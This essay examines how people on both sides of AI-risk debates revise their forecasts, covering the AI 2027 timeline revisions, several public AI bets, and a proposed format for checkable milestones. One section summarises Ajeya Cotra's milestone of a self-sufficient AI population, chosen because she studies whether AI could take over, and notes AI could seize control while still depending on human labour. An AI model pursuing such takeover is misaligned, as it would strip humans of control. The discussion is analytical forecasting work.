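For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions over about two decades from 284 political and economic experts who made forecasts for a living. Those who were wrong used a few defences. Some said they had been almost right because the event they predicted had nearly happened, and others said they were wrong only about timing and would soon be proved right. Tetlock had also asked experts in advance how much a result would change their minds, and those who were wrong generally changed their minds less than they had said they would.

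People on both political sides used these defences. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls what American experts said about the Soviet Union before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Liberals worried that Ronald Reagan was driving the Soviets back towards Stalinism, and conservatives thought that the Soviet system could be contained but would never change. Nobody expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, yet almost everybody felt afterwards that they had been right in some way. Conservatives now said that American pressure had forced the change they had thought impossible.

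Tetlock did find that experts who explained most things by one big idea defended their failed forecasts more stubbornly than those who drew on many smaller ideas. But single-idea experts exist on both sides of the argument about AI, so his research gives no reason to expect skeptics to revise their views better or worse than those who warn of catastrophe.

The "almost right" and "wrong only on timing" defences are both common in debates about AI. "It passed, but only with a special harness" is an example of the first, and "the danger will come with a stronger system" is an example of the second. These defences aren't always excuses, since some people are wrong only on timing.

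### Skeptics and worried forecasters in one room

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, compared eleven people who were worried about AI with eleven who were skeptical that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly human extinction or something comparably permanent. The worried participants were all specialists in the field, while the skeptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The worried group put the risk at 20 per cent and the skeptics at 0.12 per cent.

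The participants spent many hours reading the other side's material and arguing, but neither group moved far. The subtitle of the peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), describes the project as exploring the limits of this kind of collaboration. The journalist Dylan Matthews reasonably concludes that the disagreement does not come from one side having seen information that the other hasn't. The study does not support the idea that either side is more stubborn. It could not have given that idea much support, because it had only eleven people on each side, chose them because they disagreed strongly, and did not separate their beliefs from their occupations.

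Changes in percentage points are also a misleading measure of stubbornness when two people start so far apart. Suppose both see evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a person at 20 per cent should rise to about 71 per cent, and a person at 0.12 per cent should rise to about 1.2 per cent. Judged by percentage points, the first would seem excitable and the second would seem to have barely listened, even though both responded to the evidence in the same way.

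The record of error is clearer on the speed of AI progress than on its danger. The 2023 project followed the Institute's larger 2022 tournament. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to the benchmark results that occurred. In 2026 the Institute concluded from newer results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

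If the skeptics' short-term forecasts were that far off, they should become somewhat less sure of their long-term ones. How much less depends on whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more probable, which the worried group generally believes and a skeptic may deny. A skeptic who denies it can keep their estimate near 0.12 per cent without contradicting themselves, unless they chose a low number because they thought powerful AI was many years away.

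Forecasters don't always underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose participants predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would be 88 per cent by the end of 2025. The actual best score was 81 per cent. The leading AI companies' combined revenue, however, was about twice what participants predicted. By choosing which result to quote, someone could use the same survey to argue that forecasters are too cautious or too optimistic.

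### Dates that moved both ways

The best record of how people who warn of catastrophe revise their numerical forecasts comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have since published their earlier forecasts in the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table shows the year by which each thought there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

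| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | None on record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 (given early in the year) | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The early figures are less reliable than they look. Kokotajlo's 2070 figure is a guess based on the 30 per cent chance he gave of human-level AI by 2040. One of his 2020 estimates was for a "point of no return", and one from 2023 was for when AI could automate 99 per cent of remote jobs.

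Lifland moved his AI forecasts earlier at every step from 2021 to April 2025. In 2021 he gave a little over a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036. By July 2022 he had raised this to about 20 per cent, and by the middle of 2024 his median for AGI was 2035. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that a forecaster is reacting too little to new evidence, because they could have predicted each revision from the previous ones. One plausible reason, which Lifland gives himself, is that in 2021 he was discounting the views of people who worked on AI and AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who expected AGI soon. In 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks.

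After *AI 2027* came out, both men moved the other way for most of a year. Lifland attributed his change in July 2025 partly to corrections to their forecasting model and partly to evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo wrote in November that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. The revisions made both men look wrong about the year in their title and weakened the case for the urgent action they wanted, so they are hard to explain as an attempt to protect a conclusion.

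Their forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites newer models and faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo also changed a requirement. He had thought that AI would need to complete, 80 per cent of the time, coding tasks that take a person three years before a company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI. He cut this to one year "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". This change deserves more suspicion, because he lowered the requirement after a system impressed him, and doing so brought the forecast event closer. He did at least disclose the change and give both numbers, and the event itself stayed the same. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what length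 of task corresponds to that event. They added an estimate based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also discuss where their model might have gone wrong.

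They were quick to admit the error, but they may have revised too far. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI's share of the speed-up would be only about 1.2, which would have been much less of a surprise. One of their new forecasts, February 2027, comes from keeping the old model and discarding every simulated future that doesn't match the METR estimate. But a model that gave the observed result less than a 4 per cent chance may be wrong, and the few futures that match may be wrong in the same way. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't have this problem, mostly point to late 2027 or 2028.

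In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but puts the chance of such AI in 2027 at under 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. He also complains that many of them are correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their work was going. If he is right, their mistake was revising too little in earlier months, which a record of revisions doesn't show.

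### Marking their own work

AI Futures Project also graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concludes that measurable progress went at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached the predicted $500 billion about four months late.

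The 65 per cent figure depends on how the results are combined. The average over individual predictions is 75 per cent, and the median is 84. The authors averaged over categories instead because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they thought would distort the result. That is a sensible reason, and the choice made their scenario look worse. They were easier on themselves over coding tasks. The length of task that AI could handle grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. They report both numbers, but readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for what the authors told the public.

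They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, which is weaker evidence. They admit that one passage was already true when they published it. They had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. They couldn't decide whether Grok's "MechaHitler" episode counted, because users had only partly provoked it, but another reader might have marked that prediction wrong.

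The grading makes "wrong only on timing" a claim people can check by seeing whether the predicted events happen within set windows. If events unfold at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, AI's rise from full coding automation to superintelligence falls between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In a July note on the same post, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent, and the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

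But all these revisions and grades concern *when* powerful AI will arrive. The forecasters also believe that companies aren't on track to make such AI safe, and none of these numbers tests that belief. Their estimate of the pace can change for years while the claim that would justify the alarm stays the same. Barnett and his co-founders complained of the same gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, although far more of AI 2027's view is open to refutation.

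### Who gets noticed

Forecasters who give dates risk having their revisions exaggerated. In early 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, and that several newspapers had compared the *most likely* year from the old scenario with the *median* from a new forecast. When AGI could come soon but might take decades, the median is later than the most likely year, so the comparison exaggerates the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

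The *AI 2027* team accepts part of the blame for not reporting its old medians prominently. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that they tried to depict what they thought most likely on the important points, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. One of the scenario's authors had a median of 2031, which a reader could hardly have known from a scenario called *AI 2027*.

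The Guardian would have had nothing to report about somebody who had said only that AGI was "coming soon." Similarly, Gary Marcus keeps being accused of moving his goalposts partly because he wrote down tasks that people can check, while a critic who says that machines will never *really* think has nothing to explain when one passes a test. Failures to revise are also harder to notice when no event exposes them. People can write about a machine doing something that a skeptic said it couldn't, but they have no event to write about on the day when a system could have caused a disaster and didn't.

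So the kind of claim each side makes seems to explain most of the apparent difference, and visibility explains a good part of the rest. The evidence that the two sides differ in character is poor. Character may still affect what a person chooses to claim, because someone who hates being wrong can choose a claim that nothing will ever contradict.

### Counting revisions fairly

Nobody seems to have measured how often and how far each side revises its views. A researcher doing so would have to choose the people before looking at their records. Choosing them for famous reversals would overrepresent people who make checkable claims, and choosing them for famous warnings would overrepresent people who were conspicuously wrong.

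The researcher would then have to keep the question fixed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a definition can also shift an answer by ten to fifteen years. A person who answers one version of the question in 2023 and another in 2026 could therefore appear to have moved their forecast by decades when their view hasn't changed.

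The count must also include the times when somebody should have revised and didn't. Tetlock's method can identify these, because he compared how far each expert changed their mind with how far they had said they would. For people who made no such commitment, the researcher can only estimate how surprising the result should have been to them, and both sides should be able to comment on the estimates before anyone sees the totals. The researcher should measure changes in odds rather than percentage points, so that people with very low or very high probabilities don't look immovable.

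Finally, each claim should be compared with claims of the same kind. Comparing skeptics' predictions about particular tasks with their opponents' predictions about superintelligence would be unfair. Better comparisons would use dated forecasts from both sides, or claims from both sides that something will *never* happen. Sarma and colleagues say that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking anyone's record, so some of these groups would be very small at first.

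Somebody other than the forecaster should do the grading. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. The grader found three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade, and stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict. Leaving out the four unsettled predictions gives Aschenbrenner three out of four, and counting them as failures gives him three out of eight. Anyone comparing skeptics with those who warn of catastrophe would have to choose one of these rules before grading, because a prediction of disaster by 2100 will be too early to grade for a long time.

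## Writing milestones that limit later disputes

A person who states a milestone can settle most of the grading rules in advance, while nobody knows whom they will favour. A full statement covers five things:

1. What a pass would show, and what a failure would show. The speaker should say whether passing is sufficient for general intelligence, necessary for it, evidence of it, or just something they think no machine will do.
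2. How probable a pass is, and how strongly the speaker will believe the hypothesis after each result.
3. The test conditions, including the deadline, the number of attempts, the time allowed, and any help the system may get from people or software.
4. The judge, who should have no stake in the result, and a rule for doubtful cases.
5. The narrow solutions that would void a pass, and how the judge would detect each one.

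The list of narrow solutions has to be specific, because a vague entry like "memorization" would let the speaker reject any pass. If a machine passes by a narrow solution that isn't on the list, the speaker can say so and be less impressed, but should still count the pass and admit that they didn't foresee the solution.

A single loosely defined term can decide a dispute. In 2026 an AI skeptic proposed a bet that no "occupational category" in the US labour statistics would lose half its jobs by February 2029. The economist Arnold Kling pointed out in *AI and the Economy* that the skeptic could lose the bet if a tiny sub-category fell from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Even detailed terms still need a judge. According to interest.co.nz, people who bet that Nvidia's Jensen Huang would be Time's 2025 Person of the Year won on one prediction market and lost on another.

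Estimating the probability of a pass also makes the speaker check how fast scores are already rising. In 2022 Matthew Barnett, who later wrote the post about MIRI, and Tamay Besiroglu bet at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of several milestones by the end of 2025. Barnett has since written on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that they would very probably lose. He said he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones, and that past trends already implied a loss unless progress slowed a lot.

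### A bet about pictures

In June 2022 the best image generators could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but they tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. Scott Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to go away with a few months of research. A commenter called Vitor replied that the generators failed because they lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence.

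Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a $100 bet at even odds between Alexander and an opponent. On 1 June 2025, the best available image generator, chosen by Alexander, would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

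| Date | Generator | Prompts right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3 of 5, then 1 of 5 | Alexander, then a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | The same company |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing |

After three months Alexander announced that he had won. Commenters objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff look at the pictures. They accepted the cat in a top hat but rejected the llama, whose bell looked more like a globe, and the farmer, whose red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait for the full three years. The objectors were right on procedure, whether or not the pictures qualified, because Alexander was a party to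 the bet and had judged his own pictures almost three years before the agreed date.

The terms also left room for luck. A generator that gets each scene right one time in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of getting a given prompt right at least once in ten tries, and about a 77 per cent chance of doing so on at least three of the five prompts. GPT-4o drew all five on its first try. Alexander thinks in hindsight that the judges were right to dismiss the earlier generators, which got some pictures right by coincidence.

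The terms of the bet didn't specify what a win would show. Alexander takes the win as support for his view that real understanding is just matching deeper patterns, but Vitor had never agreed that the pictures would test this. Vitor's own reasoning does commit him to accepting either that the generator has a model of the world or that drawing the scenes doesn't require one. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, another reader, pressed about his own 2022 views, asked which of his claims was supposed to have been wrong. Alexander also had a claim to take back, because the problem took about three years to go away rather than a few months.

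### An economist's midterm

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan published a bet with Barnett in *AI Bet!* (Caplan 2023). ChatGPT had just got a D on his labour economics midterm, and Caplan thought that at least 95 per cent of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, which will get one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A on at least five, and loses $500 otherwise. Barnett paid in advance, and the sum allows for expected inflation.

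Caplan grades the exams himself. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an older one. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is canceled.

GPT-4 came out two months later and scored 73 out of 100 on the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029, and that "base rates have clearly failed me". He had posted the exam on his blog, so he first suspected it was in the training data. Friends assured him it wasn't, but he checked by giving GPT-4 an exam from an entirely new course. Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 got the top score.

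Caplan still didn't concede, because he thought he had a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning by luck. The arithmetic supports him, since an AI that earns an A nine times in ten still has an 11 per cent chance of missing an A on two or more of six exams. Barnett also gave GPT-4 an A, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, and wasn't sure that it would win the bet either. By February 2025, Manifold users gave Caplan a 7 per cent chance of winning. The bet stays open until 2029, but Caplan was right to change his mind in 2023 rather than wait for the payout.

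Commenters complained that Caplan took points off for disagreeing with his politics, for example when GPT-4 didn't say that the point of a universal basic income experiment is to show the policy's supporters that they are wrong. The complaint is fair for that question. But such a bias would have lowered the AI's marks and helped Caplan win his bet, so it makes the high marks more convincing.

### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

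The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, looked for a question on which their views of AI gave different odds, and found one in the IMO. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 per cent chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 per cent for gold.

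They staked no money. Instead Christiano wrote down how far a gold medal would move him.

| Christiano's belief | In 2022 | After a gold | After no gold (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | About 24% |
| "Hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's power | 30% | 50% | About 28% |

The last column follows from his other numbers. It barely differs from the first because he was already 92 per cent sure that no AI would win gold.

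Christiano also said that a gold medal would mostly test one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. He said a gold medal would give Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", since Yudkowsky's odds made that result twice as probable as his own did, and that a silver medal would change nothing. Yudkowsky commented on the post but didn't add a list of his own, so only Christiano had committed himself to an interpretation.

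The wording caused a quarrel three years later. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8 per cent was for a system built before the contest. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader argued that a new model should count if it solved the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another said that this ignored the words "built before the IMO". Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest would count. He later added conditions, which Manifold reproduces and which are a good model for anyone stating a milestone:

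- The system gets the same four and a half hours a day as the students.
- It can write many proofs but has to pick one itself, and only complete solutions count.
- Its builders must fix the software and the computers beforehand. They can't make a hundred attempts and report the best.
- People can translate a problem into formal language, but not in a way that would help a human competitor.
- A company can grade its own system if the marks look defensible. If a result is truly doubtful, Christiano settles on his own probability that the proofs deserved gold.

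On 12 July 2025 traders put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad at 45 per cent. Within days Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each announced a language model that solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that the contest's graders marked Google's proofs and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Christiano's grading rule covered both methods.

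His conditions did not cover the general hints and the collection of good solutions that Google gave its model. They also did not address a problem raised by the mathematician Terence Tao, who compared AI companies to a team leader who quietly withdraws from the contest if none of the students does well. If enough companies try and only the successful ones announce their results, any one success is weaker evidence.

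Christiano gave separate odds for AI winning a gold medal and for AI solving the hardest problem, so he was wrong about the medal and right about the problem. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome of the forecast not very clear-cut, because he had mostly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model did. But he had also said that a gold without the hardest problems would shift his view in the same direction, though by less.

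A comment on Christiano's 2022 post says that the market settled as yes "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky posted nothing later in that discussion, and Christiano doesn't say there whether he raised his estimates as promised. Shortly before the result, Christiano had admitted that his first guesses in 2021 were far too confident, which he called a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are. He added that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

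### The panel that never sat

The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft required an expert panel to verify any claim of AGI, but it had no publicly known test for AGI. According to Scientific American, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI said it had reached AGI, and had rights to its models through 2032 even after that. Microsoft would therefore have lost less from a declaration than under the original terms.

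OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause on 27 April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, however far the technology advances. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), the panel no longer exists and OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a person familiar with Microsoft's position says the company gave up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer has to worry that OpenAI will trigger the clause.

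This was sensible for the two companies, because a contract that depends on a term with no agreed definition can easily lead to a lawsuit. But when OpenAI welcomed its users to the "AGI era" that September, nobody was responsible for checking the claim.

### Cotra's replacement for AGI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, argued for dropping the term AGI and naming clearer milestones. Someone had just claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. She disagreed, because it couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as run a profitable vending machine, but she saw little value in arguing about it. Language models are already fairly general and fairly intelligent, so in her view the term "practically begs to be watered down".

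Her replacement is a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that would keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings. To keep growing, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build power stations, and eventually invent new technology as materials ran out.

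She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it could sustain itself would also destroy itself, so self-sufficiency has to come first. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten. She expects many people who say we already have AGI to find this crazy. She sees that as an advantage because the milestone exposes a disagreement that the phrase "virtually all cognitive tasks" hides.

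The importance of Cotra's milestone is clear, and a company can't meet it by choosing a convenient definition. But it is hard to judge whether the milestone has been met, because nobody can run the test. Cotra expects a period when a few people still work in scattered parts of the supply chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are. The milestone also depends on deployment, since capable systems wouldn't count if people still ran the power stations. She thinks companies in the AI industry would automate within a couple of years of being able to, but someone who doubts that could agree with her about what AI will be able to do and still forecast a much later date.

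Self-sufficiency would also be a late warning. Cotra says AI systems could take control while still depending on people for physical work, and that nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before adopting safeguards. A smaller milestone, such as AI and robots running a chip factory for a month with no people inside, would come earlier and be possible to judge.

### Rewriting a vague milestone

In a definition quoted in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs". He put the chance of it by 2027 at 25 per cent. This is better than most definitions, but it leaves open whether 2027 means the start or the end of the year, whether to count job titles or workers, and who decides that a system is intelligent enough. A reader tried to turn the forecast into a bet that employment in knowledge work would fall by 5 per cent by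 the end of 2027. That is easy to check, but employment depends on more than AI's capability. It could hold steady because firms are slow to adopt a capable system, or fall because of a recession.

A full statement that keeps to ability might look like this:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | By the end of 2027 a single AI system can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs as well as a typical new employee, counting each job by how many people do it |
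| Test | The judge draws 20 jobs at random from an official list. In each, the AI and three qualified new employees do the same work remotely for three months, for an employer with no link to the developer |
| Help | The AI gets the same instructions, files and feedback as the employees. It has one attempt at each job, and the developer can't change it after the draw |
| Pass | In at least 18 of the 20 jobs, reviewers who don't know whose work they are reading rate the AI's at least as highly as the middle employee's |
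| Judge | A named labour economist with no stake in any AI company. A doubtful job counts as a failure |
| Void if | People secretly did some of the work, the developer had trained the AI on that employer's files, or the employer redesigned the job to suit the AI |
| Probability of a pass | 20 per cent |
| Belief in the hypothesis | 25 per cent now, 85 per cent after a pass, 10 per cent after a failure |
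| What a pass wouldn't show | That AI can do physical work or original research, or that it is dangerous |

The final beliefs are calculated with Bayes' rule. A system that could do exactly 90 per cent of the jobs would pass about 68 per cent of the time, because 20 jobs is a small sample. The table assumes that systems that fall short would pass 4 per cent of the time, although one that could do 80 per cent of the jobs would pass about 21 per cent of the time. Anyone who disagrees with these guesses can substitute their own before the test, and everyone can see the effect.

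The statement is also much easier to train for than Alexander's sentence. Once it is public, a developer can build practice versions of every job on the list. The random draw stops anyone from preparing for only 20 of them. But three months is too short to show whether the AI would still be any good after two years, when an employee would know the firm well. Reviewers who see only finished work would also miss much of what colleagues do for each other.

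Barnett and Besiroglu's bet shows how large this gap can be. AI has since met the bet's benchmark and mathematics items, but three years after they offered the bet, it had still not met the two practical ones, which called for a robot that handles dishes at close to human speed and a Tesla that almost never makes a major mistake.

Even a well-run test can fail to measure the ability that matters. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. The medal mainly showed that the models had become reliable enough to write five complete proofs in one submission each. Christiano could still learn a good deal from the result because he was comparing it with his 2022 expectations, while Epoch AI was comparing it with AI's abilities a few months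 earlier. But neither could learn whether AI was capable of the creative work that problems of intermediate difficulty require, because that year's contest happened to have none.

Milestones about results in the world are much harder to train for than tests. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes an attempt to make "stuff is going to get extremely crazy" precise. Karnofsky wins $5,000 from Caplan if, in some year up to 2044, the world economy is at least four times as large as in 2024 or at most half as large. Otherwise he pays Caplan $1,000. No company can meet those conditions by practising, but Karnofsky would win whether there was a boom or a catastrophe, and he may have to wait twenty years for the result. Someone who wants an early and meaningful answer probably has to state two milestones, a test that could be run soon and a result in the world that it is supposed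 to predict, and say beforehand which one counts if they conflict.
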